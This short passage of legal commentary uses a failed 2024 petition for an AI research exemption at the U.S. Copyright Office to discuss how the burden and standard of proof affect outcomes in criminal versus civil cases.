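The failed 2024 petition for an AI research exemption shows that people with a good cause can lose when they bear the burden of proof. The U.S. Copyright Office stressed that refusing an exemption was not a judgement on the merits of the activity.

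The standard of proof has a similar effect, because a prosecutor who must prove a harmful purpose beyond reasonable doubt will lose many cases that a civil plaintiff could win. The higher standard is easier to justify when the defendant could go to prison than when a court would only order him to take down a web page, because a mistaken order harms him much less and a court can reverse it.
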